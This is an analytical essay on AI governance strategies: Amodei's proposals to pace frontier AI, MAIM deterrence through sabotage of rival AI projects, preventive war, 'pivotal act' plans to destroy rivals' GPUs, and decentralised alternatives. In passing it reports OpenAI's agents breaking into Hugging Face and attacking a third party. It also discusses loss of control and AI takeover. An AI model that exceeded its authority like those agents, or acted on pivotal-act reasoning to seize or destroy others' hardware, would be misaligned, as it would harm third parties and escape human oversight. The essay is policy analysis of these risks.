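The US government has been more willing to slow AI development in China than at home. Three successive administrations have restricted China's access to advanced chips, and Amodei supports three bills that would tighten the controls. A law to slow American companies would have a better chance after January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. However, Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects a cool response from the White House.

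### Slowing rivals without banning them

Goertzel's AI nanny would shut down a rival project that threatened its control. Amodei's proposals would let a Chinese company train any model it could with the chips it could get, and let an American competitor build AGI after passing the tests and waiting its turn. A company whose model failed could fix it and try again. These allowances make the plan easier to accept than a ban. It would also be much easier to start, because the export controls already exist.

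Keeping a trusted developer ahead leaves the danger in place for longer. A laboratory that is 12 months behind will reach the same capability 12 months later, and if its AI is unsafe then, the leader's good behaviour won't have prevented the catastrophe. Yudkowsky would ask what the leader did with the year. It could publish a reliable alignment method and hope others used it, or use its more powerful AI to stop them, which would be the pivotal act again. Amodei hopes the lead will give democracies enough leverage to negotiate. He also expects AI to be among the best defences against careless or malicious AI, so a leader with better systems could protect others without shutting anyone down.

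Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react if the Americans gained an overwhelming advantage. China might negotiate, or it might decide it had to act before the gap widened. Bauschard also asks why anyone should assume the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh armies, factories and alliances. If nobody could control it, being ahead would affect only which laboratory the disaster started in.

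Slowing a rival can also have almost the same effect as banning it. Export controls delay China's laboratories because China has its own chip industry, but a country with no chip industry and no way into the coalition could not train a frontier model at all. The New Indian Express points out that India, which it ranks third in AI, would suffer from every measure designed to slow China. Amodei would let India join the coalition, but on the earlier members' terms.

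### Is it a cartel?

Critics noticed that Amodei was asking for permission to do something like forming a cartel, in which competitors agree to limit output or competition for their own benefit. Nicholas Felstead had already warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (June 2026) that antitrust law might prevent laboratories from agreeing to a pause.

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that strict rules would crush start-ups that can't afford to comply, leaving the market to Anthropic and other established companies. It also questions the independence of the evaluators. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and has assessed Anthropic, says it takes no money from AI companies, but it gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister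 Daniela. Anthropic is also paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it.

Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) explains how a company could profit from rules that cost it money. Anthropic's evaluators are an expense, and they become an advantage only if the government makes competitors bear the same expense. The economist Bruce Yandle used the term "Bootleggers and Baptists" for alliances between people who support a rule on moral grounds and people who profit from it. Baptists wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales, and bootleggers liked the ban because it closed their legal competitors. Il Foglio thinks Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has both the Baptists' moral motive and the bootleggers' commercial one.

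Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks accused Amodei of regulatory capture, or bending regulation to serve the industry it is supposed to control. He told the companies to slow down if they were frightened, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Trump instead asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for rules that would bankrupt them. These objections conflict, because the same rules can't both bankrupt Anthropic and make its position secure.

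Dave Karpf, another critic, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but thinks the industry can't be trusted to restrain itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he notes that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he adds that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the sale, which went ahead in November. Amodei gives bank supervisors as a precedent for his evaluators, but bank supervisors are effective because the government can punish a bank. An evaluator invited in by Anthropic has no such power.

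Amodei answers some of these objections. He agrees that self-regulation by large technology companies isn't enough, so he wants legislation. He would let states pass stricter laws than Congress, and a company that obeyed the rules could still be sued for harm. Anthropic's June framework would also exempt most newcomers, such as a start-up with 20 employees, though probably not a company about to overtake Anthropic. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework would apply only to developers who train models with more than 10^25 operations and either have over $500 million in AI revenue or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

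Sacks's advice to slow down voluntarily affects only the companies that take it. He relies on the threat of lawsuits to keep the others careful, but OpenAI's agents attacked a third party rather than OpenAI's customers. A court can also award damages only after the harm is done, which would be impossible after human extinction. If people survive but the harm is large enough, the company won't have enough money to pay for it.

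Anthropic's motives don't determine whether its proposals are good. A company may profit from a rule that also saves lives, as seat belt makers do when the law requires seat belts. A sincere motive doesn't make a bad rule better, either. The New Indian Express doubts the claim of regulatory capture because the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic in March, and a company rarely controls an official who is punishing it. That is some evidence about Anthropic's influence, but it doesn't show whether a 90-day wait would make AI safer.

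The waiting period doesn't look much like a cartel's rule. In Anthropic's version, it applies to models that advance the frontier, so a law written the same way would burden the leader most and let followers catch up. The antitrust waiver is more suspicious, because it would let the largest companies meet and agree how fast to compete. A regulator could remove much of that danger by setting the limits itself. The problem with the evaluators is that Anthropic chooses them and, in Accenture's case, pays them. Zvi Mowshowitz also reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that laboratories have let evaluators in without showing them everything an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets. A government could fix these problems by choosing the evaluators, paying them from a levy on the industry and fining companies that hid things from them.

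### Or is it too weak?

Campaigners for a ban think Amodei asks for far too little. ControlAI's bill would make deliberately automating AI research a crime, but Amodei would allow it after a wait, as long as people stayed involved. In response to the November essay, Representative Greg Casar repeated his call for a ban on AI too powerful for people to control.

The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the September plan to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thought the driver should stop. After reading about the 14-day wait, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) that the driver was slowing only to about 85.

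A simple calculation supports him on Anthropic's voluntary wait. Suppose, as Häggström does, that Claude would take six more generations to get from the start of rapid self-improvement to a dangerous level. Six 14-day waits would add at most 84 days. Amodei's proposed legal minimum would add between 360 and 540 days, which is close to the lower end of the extra year or two he wanted in September. So the law might do roughly what Amodei hopes, if the waits stopped progress and every company at the frontier had to observe them. Anthropic's experiment would do much less, though it might reveal problems with the rule before Congress wrote it into law.

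Amodei rejects a complete stop because he thinks authoritarian states might build AI first, people would lose great benefits, and companies can build it safely. The first reason is an objection only to stopping alone, so Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included China and everyone else who mattered. If he would, his disagreement with MIRI is mainly about whether such a deal is possible. If not, his position depends heavily on his belief that AI can be developed safely. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of why Amodei thinks the company would realize this in time.

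## The case for deterring rivals by threat of sabotage

Amodei hopes that a long American lead would persuade China to negotiate. Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) think China might attack American AI projects instead. The idea comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI. They argue that any country close to building superintelligence would invite sabotage from its rivals, and that governments expecting this would hold back. The name echoes the nuclear doctrine of Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD).

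### Why a rival would interfere

Suppose the Pentagon learns that a Chinese laboratory is months away from superintelligence. China may be able to dominate the United States if the laboratory keeps control of its AI, and the disaster will spread beyond China if it doesn't. Either outcome gives American officials a reason to disable the project, so they don't need to know which is more likely. Even an official who thinks runaway AI is science fiction has a reason to disable the project if they believe a Chinese superintelligence would be powerful.

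In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to MAIM's critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) doubt that American promises to use AI peacefully would reassure Russia. They think a country with superhuman AI scientists could invent weapons faster than others could respond to them, and might even make other countries' nuclear deterrents useless.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, are less sure that anyone would get so far ahead. When they wrote in April 2025, China was only about six months behind. They thought it could probably steal an American model, and that a lagging country could protect its nuclear forces well enough to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs do AI research with no human help, could turn a short lead into a huge one. They quote Sam Altman on the possibility of doing a decade's research in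 a year, or even a month. A rival six months behind would be missing five years' worth of ordinary research at the first rate and sixty years' worth at the second. Human oversight would also be weakest during a recursion, which would raise the risk of losing control.

Hendrycks and Khoja also think sabotage would work, at least for now. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too big and hot to bury easily. Security at most laboratories is poor, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang oppose an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, which a congressional commission had endorsed, because they think rivals would find the site and wreck it.

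### The escalation ladder

Under MAIM, a worried government would start with mild measures and move to harsher ones only if the rival carried on. It would first spy on the project, which intelligence agencies do anyway. It could then secretly degrade a training run, mount a larger cyberattack, and finally destroy data centres by force. Each step would show the rival how seriously the government took the threat and give it a chance to stop before the next one.

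Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang know this could go badly wrong, so they propose ways to keep it stable:

- Governments would explain in advance which kinds of AI project would provoke which response.
- They would build data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people.
- They would let rivals see enough to tell a bid for superintelligence from a data centre that runs chatbots. An AI inspector might read a laboratory's code and report only whether it complied, which would protect trade secrets.
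- They would avoid hardening AI projects so heavily that rivals could no longer disrupt them.

Under the last measure, a country would leave some of its most valuable property open to attack. Hendrycks would still protect it against terrorists and disloyal employees, because MAIM can't deter a terrorist group that has no AI project to lose. *Superintelligence Strategy* therefore combines deterrence with chip tracking and other controls meant to keep dangerous AI away from such groups.

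### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name invites a comparison with MAD, but the two work differently at almost every step.

| Step | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What triggers a response | A nuclear attack | A project that seems likely to produce superintelligence |
| When the response comes | After the enemy uses the weapon | Before the weapon exists |
| How the other side detects the trigger | It sees missiles coming | It pieces together evidence from spies, chip purchases and data centres |
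| What the response destroys | The attacker's country | The rival's AI project |
| Why the threat is believable | Enough weapons survive a first strike to retaliate | AI projects remain vulnerable to sabotage |
| What counts as success | No nuclear war | No successful bid for dominance while states develop better verification |

Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence work. They think MAIM lacks four of them, including clear red lines and clear attribution, and that the other three are doubtful. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong test, because MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation. If a training run mysteriously fails, the victim may never find out who sabotaged it, but the prospect of more failures can still discourage the next attempt. This seems a fair answer to the objection about attribution.

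The timing is harder to defend. Under MAD, a government that receives an uncertain warning can wait, because its submarines will survive to retaliate, but under MAIM it may lose its only chance to act by waiting. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War by making a first strike the policy, whereas nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to get away with one. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM is pre-emptive and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but China, unlike Iran, could respond with nuclear weapons.

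### Many enforcers and no judge

MAIM changes who enforces the rule against rival projects. A guardian AI would police everyone but itself. MIRI's draft treaty would at least have a council, though members could sometimes act alone. Under MAIM, Washington and Beijing would each decide whether the other's projects had gone too far, and neither could appeal to anyone else. The rule would treat the two roughly equally, since neither would be allowed to build superintelligence.

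The rule would also no longer be mainly about safety. If a careful American laboratory built an AI that did exactly what Washington wanted, Beijing might find it more frightening than a careless laboratory's AI. To satisfy its rivals, a laboratory would therefore have to convince them that nobody would use its system to dominate them, which is much harder than proving that the system is safe.

Most countries couldn't credibly threaten sabotage themselves. Brazil, for example, couldn't disable an American or Chinese project, though it would suffer if either got out of control. It would have to hope that one superpower stopped the other in time.

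Russia has nuclear weapons and could threaten a great deal, but its AI industry is weak, so its rivals have little to sabotage in return. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that such a country might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. They attribute this danger to the race for superintelligence, which would exist without MAIM. But the danger also means that MAIM would be least reliable against nuclear powers that have fallen behind and have the most reason to be desperate.

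### Where the threat could fail

A government can't deter a project it doesn't know about, and a better algorithm might not show up in chip purchases at all. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. A government can also mistake a harmless project for a dangerous one. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold imagines that American spies see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing to build superintelligence. In his scenario, China is actually preparing a national cloud-computing service, and the United States attacks by mistake. A government that acts on weaker evidence will miss fewer dangerous projects but attack more harmless ones. Its rival, knowing this, may expect an attack and strike first.

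Hendrycks and Khoja answer that governments would worry and spy on each other anyway, and that MAIM would at least give them reasons to agree on inspections. That is plausible, but a public threat of sabotage also gives a laboratory another reason to hide its progress. A spy who learns how close a laboratory is to superintelligence may also steal the methods for getting there.

Even with good information, governments would need to decide when to act. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a country could approach superintelligence in steps too small for any one to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that "AGI" would be a useless red line, and propose drawing the line at a large fleet of AIs fully automating AI research. This is more specific, but it has the same gap as the Beijing scientists' red line on self-improvement, since research might not count as fully automated if a few people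 still approved the AIs' decisions. David Abecassis of MIRI has argued that a recursion might take only days or weeks, which would leave rivals almost no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections are for months or years, and that governments could set an earlier line if necessary.

They also argue that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. Laws also use vague words like "reasonable" and still influence behaviour. The legal comparison is weaker than it looks, because courts decide what "reasonable" means in a particular case, and MAIM has no court to decide whether a country has crossed the line.

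Sabotage also may not be enough of a punishment to deter a rival. Mazarr and two colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation that often works on defence, noticed that a country loses its AI project whether it obeys the threat or defies it and gets caught. Suppose a government values winning the race at 100 and thinks sabotage has a 90% chance of stopping it. Trying is worth 10 on average and giving up is worth nothing, so the government will try unless failure would bring a loss of more than about 11 in addition to the lost project. Nuclear deterrence avoids this problem because the penalty is the destruction of the country.

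Hendrycks and Khoja expect defiance to hurt the country in other ways too. The country would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research, and its rivals would take its defiance as proof of hostile intentions. They also have the more modest aim of pushing a determined country away from the riskiest methods even if it keeps going. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, likewise expect deterrence to slow AI down without stopping it permanently. They see some merit in this because mutual deterrence would slow both sides, while in a race each side tries to slow only the other.

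The attack itself might not work. Mazarr says neither superpower could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Part of the disagreement over whether sabotage would work is about its goal, since crippling a country's whole AI industry takes far more force than delaying one huge training run. But Wildeford and Delaney note that the owner could rebuild the data centre or train the model somewhere else, so the attacker might have to strike repeatedly.

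Each repeated act of sabotage would be another chance for the conflict to escalate. Wildeford and Delaney observe that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. China might therefore prefer to risk American domination rather than nuclear war, and never carry out its threat. The United States could encourage that choice by promising massive retaliation, hardening its data centres and hiding its progress. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only missile strikes would be left, and deterrence would become dangerously unstable.

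Hendrycks and Khoja consider a bid for total dominance the real aggression, and sabotage a form of self-defence. They expect others to come round to this view, since MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. But people accepted nuclear deterrence after seeing what happened to Hiroshima, whereas MAIM requires them to accept attacks on data centres before anyone has seen a superintelligence.

### The danger of preventive war

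A country fights a preventive war to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Rendall and colleagues note that states have often done this when they feared that a rival would gain a decisive advantage, but they see reasons to doubt that AI would lead to such a war. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and attacks may not eliminate a rival's programme. It is also hard to imagine the United States or China starting a war with a nuclear-armed country over work that looks harmless.

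Rendall and colleagues give reasons to worry that an AGI race could lead to war. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk if it saw its rival's AIs rapidly improving themselves. A race could also help turn a crisis over Taiwan and its chip factories into a war. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), doubts that superintelligence could defeat the countermeasures that protect nuclear forces. Rendall and colleagues answer that leaders who wrongly feared a disarming strike might still be quick to attack in a crisis.

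Data centres are already military targets. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. But the attacks were part of an existing conflict with the United States, so they don't show that a government would start a war to stop an AI project.

RAND's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, develops a framework for judging when governments would be tempted to attack. The Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, lists the four main considerations in a later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*: how the balance of power is likely to shift, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway. The later version concludes that war is unlikely in absolute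 terms, and that a country is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else's.

This is a problem for MAIM, which is mainly about countries stopping a leader before it wins the race. In RAND's analysis, the more likely attacker has already won and wants to stop everyone else from catching up. That is uncomfortably close to Yudkowsky's argument that the first group with an aligned AI must stop the others.

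RAND also found that attacks are most likely when leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. MAIM depends on very similar beliefs, because without them leaders would have no reason to threaten sabotage. Clark warns that if government advisers convince a president that AI could transform the balance of power, the president may take its dangers more seriously but may also become more willing to bomb a data centre.

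RAND's researchers mostly recommend making attacks harder by using dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, which is nearly the opposite of MAIM's advice. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes using resilience to deter AI-fuelled conflict, without restricting progress towards AGI. Mazarr would add formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects.

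Mazarr's plan depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, so that neither country faces sudden defeat. If he is right, governments have little reason to risk a war over a rival's progress. But a promise not to interfere would be very hard to keep if a recursion could produce a decisive lead within months. Hardened data centres would also make it harder to stop a project that was about to lose control of its AI. MAIM would keep every project vulnerable so that such a project could be stopped, but this would also expose them all to mistaken attacks.

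### A forecast and a recommendation

MAIM is both a prediction about what states will do and advice about what they should do, though Wildeford and Delaney complain that it is unclear which is meant. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, MAIM's proponents expect it to become "the default regime", and also tell the United States what it must make clear to rivals for it to work. A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, separates the two claims more carefully. The prediction is that states can cripple large AI projects and will want to if a rival gets too far ahead. The advice is to keep those projects vulnerable even when technology makes them easier to hide or protect.

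The prediction is only partly convincing so far. Powerful states can certainly spy on AI companies, and could probably damage some of their data centres. But deterrence only works if it changes what governments do, and Mazarr sees little sign that either the United States or China is thinking in these terms. Trump's refusal to slow down doesn't suggest that he fears Chinese sabotage. He might change his mind if China disabled an American training run, or if a recursion became visible.

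Governments could follow only part of this advice, talking about red lines and inspecting each other's data centres without threatening to destroy them. That would be a step towards the kind of treaty MIRI wants. Hendrycks and Khoja think governments won't quickly accept inspections without a strong reason, and that the threat of sabotage would supply one. The United States and China agreed on their channel for AI incidents without any such public threat, but a hotline is much easier to accept than foreign inspectors.

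## The case against giving anyone power to stop the rest

A guardian AI, MIRI's two-country council and the hostile superpowers of MAIM would all have the power to halt other people's AI projects. Three groups that would agree on little else might all oppose a guardian AI. Some safety researchers accept that an unsafe AGI could kill everyone but still think a developer does harm by seeking the power to stop others. Advocates of open development fear whoever ends up with that power more than they fear a world full of AI projects. Governments with weaker AI industries expect someone to use it against them.

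### The harm in planning a shutdown

By 2022, Andrew Critch had heard dozens of people in AI safety circles make a version of Yudkowsky's argument, and at least a dozen of them were serious. They argued that AGI could kill everyone, and that if the first group to build a safe one let other projects continue, one of those projects would probably build an unsafe one. They concluded that the first group should use its AGI to destroy the others' hardware.

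Critch accepts both premises, except that he would refer to the world allowing other projects to continue, which leaves open the possibility that someone else could stop them. He rejects the conclusion because the argument assumes that the company has to do everything itself. He argues that a company close to AGI will probably have developed other startling abilities along the way, which it can show to influential outsiders who had thought them impossible. Those outsiders can then help bring in regulation.

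He also thinks the plan does harm long before anyone carries it out. A laboratory that meant to shut down its rivals would need staff willing to hack other companies, release tiny robots to wreck their chips, or threaten to do so. Other organisations would be reluctant to work with such people. As the laboratory grew, recruits with more ordinary views would look like potential traitors. If it built AGI, its staff would feel pressure to use it quickly, before anyone could stop them. Departing employees would tell competitors about the plan, and those competitors, fearing for their property and perhaps their lives, would race harder and take more risks.

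One commenter doubted the part about racing, saying that companies have plenty of other reasons to race. Events since then somewhat support the commenter, because the leading companies have raced hard without any known plans to destroy one another's chips. But Critch's points about trust and haste don't depend on the race, and would apply to any laboratory that seriously planned to destroy its rivals' hardware.

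Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to destroy AI hardware in an emergency, such as an AI spreading across the internet or a reckless state building AGI unsafely. His example is a non-nuclear device that emits an electromagnetic pulse, which would ruin electronics but do less other damage than a bomb. But he objects to AGI developers planning to build and use such devices themselves.

### Pivotal processes

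Critch (2022), in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, describes a way many institutions might stop rogue AI together. He imagines an "AI immune system" made up of a far more secure internet and a network of pulse emitters that shut down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it all, but a pivotal process if one company designed the emitters, several others built them and each state installed them on its own territory. Because the process would be gradual, nobody would have to fear a sudden takeover. Critch assumes for the sake of argument that this immune system would be enough, and he admits that the coordination problems are very difficult and that humanity may not solve them.

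Yudkowsky responded by asking how the "world global dictatorship" running the emitters would monitor every computer, what violence it would use on countries that refused, and who would control its drones. He said he had talked about burning all GPUs to be frank about how frightening such plans are, and that a vague plan only sounds gentler. Another commenter noted that an emitter might in practice be a kind of missile, in which case a false alarm would mean an attack, and a suspected rogue AI in China would mean an attack on China. A third commenter thought that software able to recognise rogue AIs would have to be complicated and frequently updated, so a rogue AI could probably hack it.

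Critch's process works well for countries that agree to it. If one refuses, the others can leave a gap in the network or become a joint enforcer by installing the emitters there by force. A coalition of many states would probably be a better enforcer than a single company, because its members could check one another and more people would have a say. But in that case, Critch agrees with supporters of a pivotal act that somebody should have the power to stop a project that ignores everyone, and disagrees with them mainly about who.

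The alignment researcher John Wentworth thought governments were unlikely to act. His example was gain-of-function research, which the world hasn't banned despite many ideas for regulating it and frightening demonstrations of what it can do. Banning it should be easier than banning AGI projects, because people know what a plague looks like and no huge industry makes money from more contagious viruses. Wentworth accepted that planning a unilateral act would cause trouble, but he considered it a far easier way to prevent extinction than getting all the major governments to act together.

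Critch answered that Wentworth was judging the act in isolation. He said a laboratory would have to prepare for years, and the panic it caused during that time should count against the plan. Wentworth replied that he had allowed for this and still thought aiming for a unilateral act raised the chance of success by "multiple orders of magnitude".

This claim implies that Wentworth gave the multilateral plan less than a 1% chance of working, since two orders of magnitude is a factor of 100 and no plan can have more than a 100% chance. A year later, he conceded that he should probably lose some credit as a forecaster, because the world had moved slightly closer to governments stopping AI work.

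He may also have been too hopeful about acting alone. Another commenter asked what a team would do the day after it melted the world's GPUs, since every government would treat it as an enemy and start rebuilding the chip factories. The team would need an AI that could defeat every army, and then it would have to run the world or persuade governments to cooperate. Wentworth agreed that melting the GPUs wouldn't be enough without some way to prevent new ones. He mentioned AI-driven propaganda and nanomachines that destroy GPUs indefinitely, though not as realistic plans. So acting alone also seems to lead to something like a world government, one that hardly anyone would have agreed to.

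Critch hoped that alarming demonstrations would win over outsiders, and he has been about half right. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Amodei asked for laws that would slow his own company, while Trump called the fear of AI a hoax.

One reader of Critch's first essay suggested a contract. Laboratories would promise in advance to stop their own work if the first to build AGI asked them to, and the winner would promise to treat them well. This would make the rule against rival projects much easier to defend, because most of the people it stopped would have consented. The winner would still need force against the few laboratories that hadn't signed, and those could include the most reckless projects.

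### Goertzel without the nanny

Ben Goertzel, who proposed the AI nanny in 2011, now argues against nearly every form of central control. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, he criticises both Anthropic's wish for the option to pause and OpenAI's wish for American leadership. Inspectors can verify a pause only if advanced AI needs huge data centres that are easy to find. If it can run on scattered, ordinary computers, he thinks verification would take an "extreme global fascist regime", and even that might fail. Supporting American leadership, in his view, just means picking a side in an arms race, and the technology will reach everyone else within months anyway.

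The nanny would have had worldwide surveillance and an army of robots, so Goertzel was once willing to accept much of what he now fears. He still thinks that nobody can halt the technology and that small groups will be able to do terrible damage with it, which he once took as reasons to put one machine in charge. But the nanny also needed something like a world government, and he has lost hope of a good one. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, he tells the podcaster Shapira that a rational, benevolent and democratic world government is a pleasant idea for science fiction. He sees two realistic options for the years between the first AGI and superintelligence. Either groups in every country have their own human-level AGI, or Trump, Xi and Putin each control a big one.

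| | AI nanny, 2011 | Decentralised network, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control | One AI, with something like a world government to install it | Participants around the world, with no central owner |
| Rival projects | Stops any technology that threatens its control | Lets them continue and tries to stay ahead of them |
| Safeguards | Explicit goals and inhibitions that its makers write in | Reasoning that people can inspect, and shared governance |
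| Superintelligence | Holds it back for up to 200 years | Aims to reach it |

Like Amodei, Goertzel recommends a policy that suits his own project. His team is developing Hyperon, an AI framework that combines neural networks with logical reasoning that people can read. It is also developing a blockchain that would let Hyperon run on computers all over the world. He told Shapira that he would double the speed of everyone's AI research if he could, because he expects his group to reach AGI first. He concedes that Hyperon is in many ways less mature than the big companies' systems. If he is wrong about how soon it will overtake them, AGI may still need the big data centres that inspectors could monitor.

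An obvious weakness of an open network is that someone could copy part of it, remove its beneficial goals and run the copy for their own purposes. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*, Goertzel proposes a defence based on what he calls inference control, the system's learned skill at choosing which step of reasoning to take next. He considers this the hardest part of logical AI. Rather than store it in one place, he would use secret sharing to split it into pieces on many computers. Secure multiparty computation would then let those computers work out the next step together without revealing their pieces. A thief who copied one machine might get plenty of knowledge but not the skill to use it well.

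His goal is F < θ < C, with C far above θ, where C is the ability of the whole network, F is the ability of the most capable system that an attacker could extract with a given budget and amount of time, and θ is the level at which a system could cause a catastrophe. To protect the dangerous range between θ and C, riskier questions would need permission from more of the network. A trivial question could run on one machine, while one touching on biology, chemistry and security might need reliable computers from each field, independent validators and a vote.

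Goertzel acknowledges several ways this could fail. An attacker could collect the network's answers over a long period and train an imitation on them, much as Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of doing with Claude. An authorised group could ask for something terrible and get it. A carelessly kept log file could reveal the secret, and the network would lack full protection until it had built up enough shared experience. Even if everything worked, the scheme would only stop people from stealing his system, not from building a dangerous AI some other way.

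Goertzel admits in the first essay that an AI with a tenth of the network's general intelligence might let terrorists design a pathogen that kills most of humanity while they wait in a bunker. The network might be smarter at almost everything and still be unable to save people in time. He replies that corporate secrecy offers no robust protection against this either. This reply works fairly well against OpenAI, but less well against MIRI, whose treaty tries to prevent anyone from building such an AI.

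Goertzel's alternative still resembles a guardian in one respect. He wants "everyone's thing to be more powerful than anyone's thing", so the network would have to stay ahead of every breakaway group. Neyman's watchman AI has to remain the most capable for a similar reason. Goertzel's network would stay ahead by attracting participants rather than by closing laboratories, but a country that stayed out would still face a stronger AI under rules it hadn't agreed to. Goertzel acknowledges that he hasn't solved some problems, including the danger that rich participants will capture the network's governance.

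Shapira asked Goertzel how a balance could emerge among many people who all had superhuman AI. Goertzel expects superintelligences to cooperate, because agents that share ideas can solve more problems than agents that hide them. He worries more about the period just before superintelligence, when people will control AIs of roughly human ability and use them for human ends. A project that ignored everyone else would be most dangerous in those years, and his network might not yet be strong enough to contain it.

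### Open models and resilience

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist and a defender of open-weight models, thinks people exaggerate the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) quotes him as saying "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger", because people will get all their information through AI. If most people ask their questions to assistants from the same two or three companies, those companies can influence what most people believe. An open-weight model lets a newspaper, a university or a small country run an assistant that no foreign company can alter or switch off.

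Releasing a model's weights also means the developer can't switch it off. Anyone with the weights can train away the safeguards, as Goertzel himself warns when he argues that release alone isn't enough. Once thousands of people have a copy, a guardian AI would have to search their computers to enforce a rule against using it. LeCun can accept this because he doesn't expect an AI takeover, but someone who does would see each copy as a possible starting point for one.

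*All Watched Over* (2026), an essay that grew out of a discussion with Sam Altman, objects to central control of AI. It attributes America's 250 years of survival to checks and balances, since not all its presidents have been saints or geniuses. It argues that developers should spread power over AI from the start, because a centralised route may never lead to a decentralised future, just as bloody revolutions often lead to authoritarian regimes. This directly challenges Soares, who would let a few people stop the danger and leave the long-term choices to everyone. George Washington did give up power after a revolution, but relying on future leaders to do the same is not very safe.

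Others would regulate what people do with AI and leave its development largely open. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* points out that the AI that designs a deadly virus might also design a vaccine against it. It would have governments jointly condemn the use of AI to design such viruses without banning systems that can do both. This approach, like the purpose test in the Biological Weapons Convention, would not cover a well-meaning laboratory that loses control of its AI. The article treats that as science fiction, so it proposes no one to deal with it except the experts who would test and approve the more powerful systems.

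In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that still work when dangerous people have good AI. Alignment would be one of these defences, but they think the most neglected is resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand an attack or accident and recover.

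Some of this, such as preparing for pandemics, would be cheap, but governments rarely pay for it. *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, from the same newsletter, cites a 2019 estimate that adequate preparation would cost most countries $1–2 per person per year. At least 11 high-level panels have reported since the 2009 flu pandemic, and governments never carried out most of their recommendations. Computer security may be in worse shape, since the field has no habit of modelling catastrophes. A government could start on either problem immediately without anyone else's agreement, which isn't true of a treaty or a guardian AI.

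Kapoor and colleagues also expect more time to prepare than Yudkowsky does, because people and organisations change slowly even when technology doesn't. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives the example of a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate when its developer, Epic, tested it, but in real hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. Such failures give hospitals good reason to adopt AI slowly, but they matter less to a criminal, who can make a fortune with a hacking tool that fails two times out of three. The bottlenecks that delay AI's benefits may therefore delay its harms much less.

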